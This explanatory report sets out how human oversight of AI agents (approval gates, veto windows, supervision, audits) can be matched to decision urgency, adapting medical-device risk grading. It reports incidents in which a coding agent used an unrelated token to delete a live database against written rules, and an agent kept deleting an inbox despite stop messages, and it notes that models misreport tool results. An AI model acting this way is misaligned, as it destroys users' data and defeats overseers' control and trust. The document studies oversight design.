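# Matching human oversight of AI agents to the speed of their decisions

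## Agents, reviewers and the time between a decision and its harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as editing files, sending messages, making payments or restarting servers. Human oversight of agents covers the ways people limit, approve, watch, halt or check those actions. A reviewer is the person who must approve, reject, veto or stop a particular action. Oversight is difficult largely because an agent can generate and carry out an action within seconds, while a reviewer may need minutes to find out what it would do.

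Most agents now in use run on a large language model, a program that generates text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how these agents work as a loop. The model writes the next step towards its task. The harness, which is the software around the model, turns that text into a command, runs it, and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop starts again. The harness is a natural place for a checkpoint because each command passes through it before running.

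### Why an action is harder to review than an answer

A person reading a chatbot's answer has one text to judge, and nothing changes in the world until they use it. An agent produces a stream of plans, commands and results across several components. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents generate this material faster than people can meaningfully review it. Errors also carry over between steps, so a command that looks reasonable by itself may rest on a false result from much earlier. The agent's own account is an unreliable substitute for this review, because models sometimes misstate what a tool returned or leave failures out of their reports.

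People still take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that raised no visible error, because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would distinguish a good result from a bad one. The study is small and concerns only code, but gathering such evidence takes time in any field.

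A deletion in April 2026 shows how little a reviewer might learn from a command itself. PocketOS sells software to car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a login credential mismatch. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The command deleted the storage volume holding the live customer database in nine seconds, and Railway's programming interface required no confirmation.

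The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. A reviewer could have read it in two seconds, but would have had to look up the identifier to learn whether the volume held test data or the records of a working business. Review time, the time a reviewer spends judging a request, therefore depends much less on the length of the request than on what the reviewer has to check elsewhere.

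### A person in the loop with no chance to act

An automated system is usually said to have a "human in the loop" when a person approves or checks what it does. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that this person may be formally involved but unable to intervene in practice. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the authority to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS asks for time separately, but it arguably belongs with these four, because intervening cannot prevent harm that has already happened.

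Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, met three of the four conditions in February 2026, when an agent called OpenClaw began deleting her email inbox. She was trying it out and had told it to confirm before acting. She could see what was happening, had the right to stop it and clearly wanted to, but she had no control that worked from where she was in the time she had. The agent kept going despite the stop messages she sent from her phone, and Krebs on Security (2026) quotes her as saying that she had to run to her computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

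The PocketOS deletion also left nobody time to intervene, but for a different reason. Time available means the time from an agent's proposal to the point where waiting does serious harm. For that deletion it was practically unlimited, since nobody needed the volume gone that day. The deletion took nine seconds because of how the software was designed, which Railway could change. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's reply to the incident, reports that the company recovered PocketOS's data and that deletions through its programming interface can now be reversed for 48 hours. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) adds that its dashboard, which people used, had offered the same protection for some time. The agent used the programming interface, which had lacked it.

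In other cases the shortage of time is real, because a failure is already under way and the loss grows while people think. Designers cannot give reviewers an extra 48 hours in these cases. Whether a reviewer can intervene in time depends on response time, which runs until the reviewer starts on the request and includes any queue, and on the review time that follows. If the two together exceed the time available, the reviewer's decision comes too late.

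### Five forms of oversight

A person can act at five points in relation to an agent's action, from long before it to long after.

A preset limit is a bound on size, rate, cost or scope that somebody sets beforehand and software enforces, such as a rule that an agent may restart at most two servers an hour. It takes no human time when the agent acts, but somebody has to imagine in advance what could go wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent. Software also has to enforce the limit. PocketOS's agent sent a destructive command despite written rules against doing so. A token that worked only in the staging environment would have blocked the command. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted in this way; Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating one did not make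 the choice obvious.

An approval gate makes the agent wait for a person's approval before it acts. This requires a reviewer who is reachable and can give each request their full attention, and it delays the work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes to reduce the delay by having the software trace which planned steps depend on the action awaiting approval and continue with the others, partly because a bottleneck gives organisations a reason to cut back oversight. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the exchange as notification rather than control.

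With a veto window, the agent announces an action and carries it out after a fixed period unless someone objects. The idea is older than language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) puts a limited time to veto at the sixth of its ten levels of automation. If no reviewer answers in time, an approval gate blocks the action but a veto window lets it through, so somebody has to be paying attention during the whole period. Railway's 48 hours work in much the same way, except that the objection is an undo.

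Under live supervision, a person watches the agent work and can stop it. The person must pay continuous attention and has only the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm in which to act. Mitchell and colleagues describe the well-known problem that people who rarely need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing, which leaves them poorly prepared to intervene when they must. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may not help when an action is irreversible.

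The last check is an audit, in which someone reads the records after the event, at their own pace, and can work from a sample. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% of decision logs as an example. An audit can uncover a pattern that no single request would reveal, and the organisation can then tighten its limits, but an audit cannot prevent the first loss. *AI Agents Under EU Law* therefore considers review after the fact insufficient by itself for actions such as changing a live database, if being unable to undo them leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

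### Too little time, or too many decisions

Tempo, the speed at which decisions arrive and fall due, can create two separate problems for a reviewer: too little time for a single decision, and too many decisions in a day. Suppose one engineer receives a single request a week and has thirty seconds to answer it, while a colleague receives 400 a day, any of which could wait until tomorrow. If each request takes three minutes to judge, the colleague has twenty hours of work in an eight-hour shift. Longer deadlines would help the engineer, but the colleague's backlog would still grow. Extra reviewers would reduce the colleague's load, but a three-minute judgement still wouldn't fit into the engineer's thirty seconds.

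In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the problem for reviewers was almost entirely the volume of decisions. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme compared tax and welfare records and issued debt notices where they disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, and delaying one by a day would have done little harm. Yet the EDPS reports that many employees processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices issued. Mitchell and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in work with AI agents, called approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop looking closely at what they approve.

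Guidance tends not to separate a reviewer's workload from the time available for each decision. The EDPS checklist has a heading on realistic timeframes for review, which covers a maximum workload per shift, freedom from other tasks, and rest periods after demanding decisions. These items all concern workload, and none sets a minimum time per decision, so an organisation could satisfy every one while giving its reviewers ten seconds per case. The checklist does ask for operators' average reaction time to be measured, but under interface design.

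How much review an agent needs is also hard to predict from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review on 39.2% of tasks and the other on 29.6%. At 1,000 tasks a day, that is roughly 390 reviews versus 300. The same paper reports a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Short runs keep each review small but make reviews frequent, especially for a team that runs many agents at once.

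An urgent request that arrives behind fifty routine ones can run out of time before anyone opens it. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load per person and, when requests exceed it, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Slowing down is sound when decisions can wait, but it makes matters worse for urgent ones, so a designer has to know which requests are urgent before the queue forms.

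### An invented example: the online shop

Imagine an online shop whose servers an agent operates. The shop is invented, though each of the four actions below is of a kind that real operations teams carry out. They differ in their stakes, meaning how much damage a mistake would do, and in their urgency, meaning how fast loss grows while the decision waits. (Medical-device regulators grade software on a similar pair of scales.)

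| Action | If the action is a mistake | If the action waits |
|---|---|---|
| Archive logs | Someone fetches a file back from the archive | Disks fill up slowly, over weeks |
| Restart a web server | Some customers see an error for a few seconds | Pages keep failing, minute after minute |
| Delete old storage volumes | Data may be gone for good | The shop pays a little more for storage |
| Switch the payment database to a standby copy during a failure | Recent orders may be gone for good | No customer can pay |

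The shop keeps a standby copy of its payment database in another place, and new orders reach it after a short delay. If the main database fails, the last few orders may not have arrived yet. Switching to the standby gets payments going again but may lose those orders. Cloud providers face the same trade-off. Microsoft lets customers of its Azure SQL Database leave the decision to Microsoft, which can then force a switch before recent changes have been copied. These customers must set a waiting period of at least one hour before such a switch, because verifying the scale of an outage depends on human actions. An hour without payments might well cost a shop more than a handful of lost orders.

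Acting quickly can also cause harm, as GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) shows. A network link at the code-hosting company broke for 43 seconds. Ordinary failover software, with no AI in it, moved the main databases from the US East Coast to the West Coast. The East Coast machines still held a few seconds of changes that had never been copied across, 954 of them in one of the busiest clusters. Alerts began about two minutes after the break, and engineers took about ten minutes to establish that the databases were in an unexpected state. By then the West Coast had taken in new changes, so GitHub could not safely switch back. It lost no user data in the end, but its service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

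A one-minute window for a person to veto the switch would have closed before the first alert. An automatic one-minute delay would probably have avoided the switch, since the link had recovered by then. GitHub planned a preset limit to stop the software from moving a main database between regions. If the link had stayed down for hours, that limit would have prolonged the outage until a person stepped in.

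Each of the shop's four actions needs a form of oversight that suits the time the action allows, and no single rule works for all of them. If every action requires approval first, the web server stays down while the reviewer works through requests to archive logs. If the shop only audits actions afterward, it discovers on Monday that the volumes the agent deleted on Friday held last year's customer records.

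## Grading a decision by its significance and its urgency

Medical regulators faced a version of this problem before AI agents existed. Software that reads scans or calculates doses can mislead the doctor who relies on it, and the doctor sometimes has only minutes to notice the error. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary international group of regulators, proposed a way to grade such software. The proposal, *Software as a Medical Device*, is known by its document number, N12, and covers software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device.

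### The regulators' grid

N12 grades software on two scales. One is the significance of its information to a healthcare decision, which has three levels:

- **Treat or diagnose:** a person or another device will act on the information immediately or soon.
- **Drive clinical management:** the information guides the next test or treatment, for instance by showing which patients a doctor should see first.
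- **Inform clinical management:** the information sets out options or gathers data, and triggers no action in the near term.

The other scale grades the patient's situation. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. In a serious situation, the disease usually progresses at a moderate pace, is often curable and needs no major treatment. A non-serious condition changes slowly and predictably and can be managed with minor treatment. Together, the two scales give four categories, of which IV has the highest impact on patients.

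| State of the situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (very high impact) | III (high impact) | II (medium impact) |
| Serious | III (high impact) | II (medium impact) | I (low impact) |
| Non-serious | II (medium impact) | I (low impact) | I (low impact) |

One of the IMDRF's examples is software that analyses scans to tell whether an acute stroke comes from a blocked blood vessel or from bleeding in the brain. A drug that dissolves clots may save brain tissue if a vessel is blocked but can be disastrous if there is bleeding. Doctors choose a treatment based on the software's output, so it belongs in the "treat or diagnose" column. The situation is critical because the patient is fragile, the condition threatens life, major treatment may follow and time is short. The software is therefore in Category IV.

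Suppose the hospital instead used software that only moved suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's list. Sorting patients counts as driving, so this software would be in Category III. A program that only displayed the treatment options for stroke would be in Category II, because it would inform. The category falls as a person does more of the work between the output and the treatment. But the patient's need is just as urgent, so the lower categories depend on a person doing more work in the same time.

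### Where time enters the grid

The grid has no separate scale for time, but the definitions of both its scales refer to it. The columns are defined by whether the information leads to action immediately or soon. For the rows, the IMDRF notes that critical situations are sometimes time critical, which could affect "the user's ability to reflect on the output information". Serious situations are not normally time critical, so the user has a chance to detect an erroneous recommendation. The regulators thus recognised in 2014 that people need time to think in order to check a recommendation effectively.

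The rows also take in factors other than time. A situation can count as critical because the patients are children, the treatment is major, or the disease can kill slowly. Software for a serious situation moves up to the critical row if lay people will use it without professional support. Because severity combines urgency with these other factors, nobody can tell from the category alone how urgent a situation is.

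In another IMDRF example, software that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant is in Category IV, alongside the stroke software, because the disease may be life-threatening and time sensitive. But a dermatologist can usually take a day to consider the result and ask a colleague, whereas a stroke team cannot. This difference is very important when deciding whether a person can check each output as it arrives, even though it matters little for how carefully a manufacturer should build and test the software.

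### Grade first, add safeguards afterwards

In January 2025, the IMDRF published document N81, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk*. It supplements N12 and has a wider scope that includes software inside hardware devices. It sets no new categories but describes four degrees of autonomy, which are easy to picture in the online shop.

| Degree of autonomy | Meaning | Counterpart in the shop |
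|---|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | A user considers the output when making a decision | The agent suggests a restart and an engineer decides |
| Supervised | The output takes effect without approval, but a user supervises and can stop it | The agent restarts servers while an engineer watches |
| Conditionally autonomous | The output takes effect without a user in some cases only | The agent restarts servers alone but hands database failures to an engineer |
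| Autonomous | The output takes effect without any user intervention | The agent handles both alone |

Conditional autonomy can leave some cases without human review. In the IMDRF's worked example, software searches health records for people with prediabetes and shows a clinician only those above a risk threshold. The work is routine, so the clinician has adequate time to review each of those patients. But the clinician doesn't see anyone below the threshold, so a patient whom the software wrongly leaves out may get no review. An agent that chooses which of its actions to show a person creates the same problem.

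Two of the IMDRF's recommendations on method also work well for AI agents. The first is to assign a risk category before considering any risk controls. Otherwise a designer could give an action a low grade because a person approves it, and then cite the low grade as a reason to drop the approval.

The second is to set the probability of software failure to 1. Risk assessments usually combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, but the IMDRF says there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. The assessor therefore assumes the software fails and estimates what follows, such as how likely an error is to reach a patient. The shop would assume that the agent has picked the wrong storage volume and ask what that volume might hold. A record of 5,000 correct deletions would not lower the grade, though it could reasonably influence which safeguard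 the shop chooses.

N81 leaves open whether adding a human reviewer should lower an agent's initial risk score. Autonomy is among the characteristics that determine risk, and a reviewer reduces autonomy, but a reviewer is surely also a control. *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), treats human review as a control and leaves it out of the initial score. It also bases that score on what the agent could plausibly reach through its tools and credentials if controls failed, rather than on its normal workflow. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, a grade based on the agent's routine task would have been low, even though a token within its reach opened the live database.

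### When a clinician has no time to check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with time more directly. Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria, the fourth of which requires it to let professionals independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, such as an alarm for sepsis or stroke, does not meet this criterion because a professional is unlikely to have enough time for that review. Such software is therefore still regulated as a medical device.

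Some of the FDA's examples come in pairs that differ mainly in timing. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It does intend to regulate software that works the same way but predicts an event within the next 24 hours. It similarly distinguishes software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain from software that does so for acute pain after an injury. The calculation might be almost identical, but the professional has less time to question it in the urgent cases.

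The FDA's 2019 draft guidance used the IMDRF's distinction between driving and informing a decision, but its 2022 guidance dropped that distinction, as Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains. The FDA's emphasis thus moved from how much an output matters towards whether the person receiving it can check it, which is much closer to what a designer of agent oversight needs to know.

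The changes between 2022 and 2026 were smaller. Under the 2022 version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, software for time-critical use failed both the third and fourth criteria. The agency removed time-critical use from the third criterion on 6 January 2026 and deleted some leftover references in the 29 January version. The sentence about too little time for review was already under the fourth criterion in 2022. The law firm Covington therefore concludes that the overall approach to time-critical software is unchanged.

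The FDA made a larger change to its position on software that offers a single recommendation. In 2022 it wanted software to give professionals a list of options, and warned that people are more likely to accept a single output without looking at other information. It now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. The 2022 warning still seems relevant to agents, because their requests for approval usually contain only one proposed action.

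Covington points out that "time critical" remains undefined, and regulators have applied the idea inconsistently. Both N12 and the FDA guidance include software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose from carbohydrate intake, pre-meal blood glucose and expected physical activity. The IMDRF puts it in Category II, partly because treating diabetes is not normally time critical, but the FDA says the software supports time-critical decisions. The 24-hour example is also puzzling if the concern is only about time for review, since a day is more than enough for a three-minute check. A label such as "urgent" is therefore a poor guide unless somebody compares the time available with the time a review takes.

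In 2022, Brad Thompson, a regulatory attorney, criticized the time-critical test in the FDA's rule, arguing that Congress had put no such test in the law (BioWorld, *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*). The 2026 revision partly answers this objection by tying the test to the statute's words about independent review.

The other objection is to the FDA's evidence for its claim that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion or to miss what the system did not flag. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, objects that the agency's only support is a 2004 paper, published by an aeronautics institute before smartphones were common, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice.

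The objection is right that one old paper on time-critical decision aids is weak support for a general claim about clinicians, and that experiments on hurried clinicians are better evidence. But the fourth criterion does not depend on how well clinicians resist automated advice. If a review takes ten minutes and the decision is due in two, the professional cannot finish the review.

### Moving the grid to an agent's actions

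The significance levels, the states of the situation, the four categories, and the recommendations to grade before controls and to assume failure come from the IMDRF. The principle that urgency can prevent independent review comes from the FDA. The grading below extends their work by redefining the levels for agents, giving urgency its own grade and asking separately whether anyone can undo the action. Neither body wrote its documents to grade the actions of general-purpose agents, and no regulator has endorsed this extension.

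Each of an agent's actions should be graded separately. Under N12, software that can be used in several situations gets the highest category that applies to any of them. An agent graded this way would need the same scrutiny for archiving a log file as for switching a payment database. The IMDRF's later advice, to assess each function of a product separately, suits agents better. An action here means a command together with whatever it can affect, so deleting a test volume and deleting a live one are different actions, even if the two commands differ only by a string of letters and digits. If the software around the agent cannot tell them apart before the command runs, both need the higher of the two grades.

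Significance depends on the agent's role in the decision. An agent that reports a filling disk informs the decision, and one that recommends clearing the disk drives it. An agent that clears the disk itself belongs in the top column, where "act" replaces "treat or diagnose". Because human review is a control, an action that the agent could carry out goes in the top column even if an engineer currently approves it. All four of the shop's actions belong there, so significance separates an agent's advice from its actions but does little to rank the actions.

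An organisation grades the stakes of a decision by assuming that the agent is wrong. These stakes replace the patient's condition. For the shop, a critical mistake might be one that the business or its customers could not recover from. A serious mistake would be costly but limited, and a non-serious one would cause brief inconvenience. Each organisation has to define these grades for itself, and a hospital or a bank would define them differently.

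**One question is who could undo the action, and for how long.** N12 includes irreversible harm in its definition of severity. For agents, reversibility deserves a separate question because software can often restore an earlier state, but the chance to do so may expire. GitHub's engineers could no longer reverse the database switch by the time they understood what had happened. An undo also helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Railway's 48-hour undo would be little help with an old volume that nobody opens until the end of the year.

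Urgency should have its own grade, separate from significance. The grade should describe how fast loss grows if the agent does nothing, not what happens if it does the wrong thing. A rough band of minutes, days or weeks is enough at this stage.

A recent scheme for agents omits this last step. Burugupalli and colleagues give each use of an agent a base score from 1 to 10 for autonomy, and multiply it by factors for reversibility, transparency and impact on patients. Organisations outside medicine can replace the patient factor with another measure of consequence.

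Suppose the shop applies this formula to deleting storage volumes and to switching the payment database. Carrying out actions within approved bounds has a base score of 7. If both actions are hard to reverse (1.5), fully logged (1.0) and moderately consequential (1.5), each scores 7 × 1.5 × 1.0 × 1.5 = 15.75, which is "high". But the deletion could wait a month, while every minute of delay in switching the database loses sales. Burugupalli and colleagues say the factors are only illustrative, but changing their values would not separate the two actions by urgency, because the formula has no term for urgency. They recognise elsewhere that a reviewer needs enough time to prevent the harm.

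### Grades for the online shop

The categories below come from the IMDRF's left-hand column, with stakes in place of the patient's condition. The last two columns are the additions.

| Action | Stakes if the agent is wrong | Category | Can anyone undo it? | Loss while it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive logs | Non-serious | II | Yes, from the archive | Grows over weeks |
| Restart one web server | Non-serious | II | No, but the errors end within seconds | Grows by the minute |
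| Delete old storage volumes | Critical | IV | No, unless the host keeps a copy for a time | Almost none |
| Switch the payment database to its standby | Serious | III | Only until the standby takes new orders | Grows by the minute |

Deleting the old volumes has the highest category, but it is also the action that can most easily wait. An engineer could spend an afternoon finding out what the volumes hold, and the shop would pay only for a little more storage. The database switch has a lower category but leaves far less time for review. The two actions in Category II differ just as much in urgency, since the logs can wait until next week while a broken web server is affecting customers now. A queue sorted by category alone would put the deletion ahead of the payment failure.

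The grade for the database switch is debatable. A mistaken switch would probably lose a few orders, which is serious but limited. But GitHub's unwanted switch led to a full day of degraded service, and a shop that could not survive such a day should choose Category IV. If two people grade the same action separately and then compare their reasons, they are likely to find such disagreements before an incident occurs.

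An action's grade also depends on quantity. Restarting one web server is in Category II, but restarting every server at once would take the shop offline, so the grade should specify "one at a time". Several modest actions can also add up to a severe one. For example, if an agent archives the logs and then deletes the archive, the first action is no longer reversible. No list of grades will be complete, so a cautious default is to put any ungraded action in Category IV until someone grades it.

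### High category, no live approval

The IMDRF says that a category by itself does not imply particular regulatory controls, so Category IV does not necessarily mean that a person must approve the action. A high category does call for more assurance, meaning stronger reasons to be confident that the action will be right or that a mistake will be contained. Live approval is one source of assurance, but it depends on someone having time to give it.

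The automated external defibrillator works without such approval. This portable device treats people whose hearts have gone into a life-threatening rhythm. BioSpectrum's *USFDA springs to action to improve AEDs reliability* (2015) describes how the device senses the rhythm and then either delivers an electric shock or advises the user to deliver one. N12 does not cover it, because its software drives hardware, but on the adapted grid it would clearly be in Category IV with the highest urgency. No cardiologist approves the shock. A bystander may press the button, but few bystanders could judge whether the device has read the heart correctly, and the patient could die while the bystander looked for someone who could.

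Most of the scrutiny comes before anyone uses the device. FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015) required manufacturers to apply for premarket approval, in place of a less stringent procedure. The agency had received about 72,000 reports of adverse events between January 2005 and September 2014, according to ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016). Healio (2015) counts 111 recalls since 2005, many due to design problems or poor control of components, affecting more than two million devices. The FDA's remedy was to demand better evidence from manufacturers, and a second person at each rescue would not have fixed a faulty component.

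The reviewers of that evidence can work at their own pace. The clinical evaluation guidance in FDA's *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017) makes a similar provision for medical software, some of which may need an independent review of its test results, much like peer review. In both cases people still exercise judgement, but they do it months before the emergency.

Systems reviewed before deployment can still fail. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ZOLL Powerheart G5* (2025) records a recall of a defibrillator that already had premarket approval. A shop that lets software switch its payment database without asking would also need to keep monitoring how the switch performs and be able to withdraw the permission.

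The comparison is also limited, because a defibrillator performs one narrow task that its makers can test thoroughly. An agent that writes its own commands during an outage may do something that nobody has tested. The defibrillator is therefore a good precedent for letting the agent start a fixed switching procedure that engineers have rehearsed and reviewed, but not for letting it improvise on the payment database because time is short.

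## Working out whether there is time for a review

The shop's payment database switch is graded as urgent, but the grades do not show whether a person has time to check it. To work that out, a designer has to estimate how long a review takes from start to finish, how long the situation allows, and how much harm each minute of waiting causes.

### Where the minutes go

Suppose the main payment database fails at night and the agent asks the engineer on call for permission to switch to the standby copy. The engineer is already dealing with another request. These times are invented:

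| Step | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The engineer's phone rings and the engineer opens the laptop | 2 |
| Queue | The engineer finishes the earlier request | 4 |
| Understand | The engineer checks that the main database is really down and how far behind the standby is | 3 |
| Decide | The engineer approves or rejects the switch | 1 |
| Carry out | The software makes the switch and payments resume | 1 |

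The first two steps make up the six-minute response time, and the next two make up the four-minute review time. The two times need different remedies. A clearer screen may shorten the review by helping the engineer understand the failure sooner, but it won't shorten the response time of an engineer who is asleep when the phone rings.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) similarly divides a control-room task into detecting, understanding, deciding, executing and coordinating with other teams. The time required runs until the plant reaches the desired condition. If a reactor has to cool down, the task ends when it has cooled, not when someone opens the valve. The shop's 11 minutes likewise include the last minute, because customers cannot pay until it is over.

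The time available depends on the system, so analysts can often work it out before any emergency. In one NRC case, they simulated reactor accidents to find the latest moment an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria, then compared that limit with the time the action takes. NRC guidance on manual actions during fires calls for measuring the time required in demonstrations where staff carry out the action as far as possible.

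Sometimes there is too little time for most of these steps. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (2005), by Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba, gives the timing of several warnings. An aircraft collision-avoidance system issues its instruction 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots should respond within five seconds. A car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact.

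Comparing averages is not enough. Say the shop would suffer serious harm after 15 minutes without payments. A typical total of 11 minutes fits, but some nights will be slower. The NRC's method therefore gives both the time required and the time available a range of likely values, then calculates the chance that the first exceeds the second. The NRC notes that a few crews often need far longer than the rest. In one of the method's options, which draws on control-room data, the slowest 5% take at least 1.585 times the median. At the shop, the slowest 5% would therefore take at least 17.4 minutes, and the engineer would miss the 15-minute limit about 13% of the time. The NRC cautions that times outside the control room may vary more, which probably applies to engineers on call at home.

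The 13% chance of being late is based on people working at a normal pace. The NRC counts errors due to time pressure separately and combines the two risks as 1 − (1 − chance of error) × (1 − chance of being late). If the engineer also has a 10% chance of judging wrongly, the total chance of failure is about 22%. A manager who meets the limit by telling engineers to hurry may reduce late decisions but increase wrong ones.

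### When an approval gate pays

A review that finishes within 15 minutes may still cost more than it saves, because the shop loses sales from the first minute. The comparison needs seven quantities, with invented values for the switch:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action is wrong | 0.05 |
| L | Loss if a wrong action goes ahead | $400,000 |
| d(t) | Detection rate, the share of wrong actions a reviewer catches in t minutes | 0.5 after 4 minutes |
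| w | Response time | 6 minutes |
| c | Cost of each minute of waiting | $2,000 |
| f(t) | Chance that the reviewer blocks a right action | 0 |
| B | Cost of blocking a right action | Not needed while f is 0 |

Without a gate, the expected loss is p × L. With a gate, the shop still loses p × (1 − d(t)) × L on average from the wrong actions that the reviewer misses. It also pays c × (w + t) for the delay and (1 − p) × f(t) × B for right actions that the reviewer blocks. Subtracting one total from the other gives the test. A gate pays when

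p × d(t) × L > c × (w + t) + (1 − p) × f(t) × B

The minute for carrying out the switch drops out, because the shop spends it with or without a gate.

For the switch, the left side is 0.05 × 0.5 × $400,000 = $10,000. The engineer takes ten minutes to respond and review, which costs $20,000, so the gate loses money. If an engineer is already at the desk with nothing else to do, w is 0, so the delay costs $8,000 and the gate saves money. With the six-minute response, the gate would break even only if p were 0.10, meaning one proposed switch in ten was wrong.

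When w is 0, the gate saves only $2,000 per outage, which would not cover the cost of hiring someone to sit at the desk overnight unless outages were very frequent. Even a few mistakes by the engineer could erase that saving. If the engineer wrongly blocked 5% of correct switches, and each mistake added 30 minutes of outage at a cost of $60,000, the expected cost would rise by $2,850 to $10,850. The gate would then lose money even with the engineer at the desk.

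Deleting old storage volumes gives the opposite result. If the volumes cost $10 a day to keep, a review that takes a whole day adds $10. With the same loss and detection rate as before, the gate saves money if the agent picks a wrong volume more than once in 20,000 deletions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every step in a long chain of actions. It advises organisations to set the level of intervention by each action's risk, reversibility and complexity. Those criteria leave out the harm that waiting can cause, so an organisation using them might well add an approval gate to the database switch too.

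The formula leaves out the reviewer's time. Twenty minutes of an engineer's work at $90 an hour would add $30 to the cost of each deletion and move the break-even point to one error in 5,000. The effect on other reviews may matter more. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget, because each request adds to approval fatigue. An approval gate that saves money when considered alone might therefore cause reviewers to catch fewer errors at fifty others.

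Other models cover agents that work in many steps. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) looks for the set of stages to review that minimises the sum of review effort and the loss from a poor final result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) schedule checks to minimise the user's time, including time spent checking a result, finding the first error, correcting it and waiting for the agent to redo the later steps. They tested their schedule on 48 people with simulated agents that edited images, filled shopping carts and played a cooking game. Checks along the way cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

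Both models suit work that someone can redo. During an outage, the shop loses money even while nobody is reviewing, so its formula needs the extra term for waiting. Zhou and colleagues also assume that users recognise a wrong result when they check it, but in their preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials.

### How long a review should last

Four minutes may not be the best length for the engineer's review. A shorter review causes less delay but catches fewer errors. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off, and *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes it in animals from insects to primates. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains that the trade-off is unavoidable when information is uncertain, because a more accurate answer requires more information, which takes longer to gather.

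The effect is easy to see in urgent choices. *Decoupling speed and accuracy in an urgent decision-making task* (Salinas, Scerra and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which choices ranged from random to fully informed, depending on how much time there was to process the visual information. Preparation for the movement began early in either case, so a response could be under way before the information influenced it.

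A simple detection curve for the engineer is d(t) = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−0.245t)). Detection starts at zero, rises quickly and levels off towards 0.8, so the engineer would miss a fifth of wrong switches even with unlimited time. The table assumes that the engineer starts the review at once.

| Review time (minutes) | Detection rate | Loss avoided | Cost of delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | $3,500 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
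| 2.7 | 0.39 | $7,700 | $5,400 | $2,300 |
| 4 | 0.50 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| 6 | 0.62 | $12,300 | $12,000 | $300 |
| 8 | 0.69 | $13,700 | $16,000 | −$2,300 |

Each percentage point of detection is worth $200 here, since p × L is $20,000. Another minute costs $2,000, so it has to add ten points to be worthwhile. The best stopping point comes when detection is rising at exactly that rate:

$20,000 × 0.8 × 0.245 × e^(−0.245t) = $2,000

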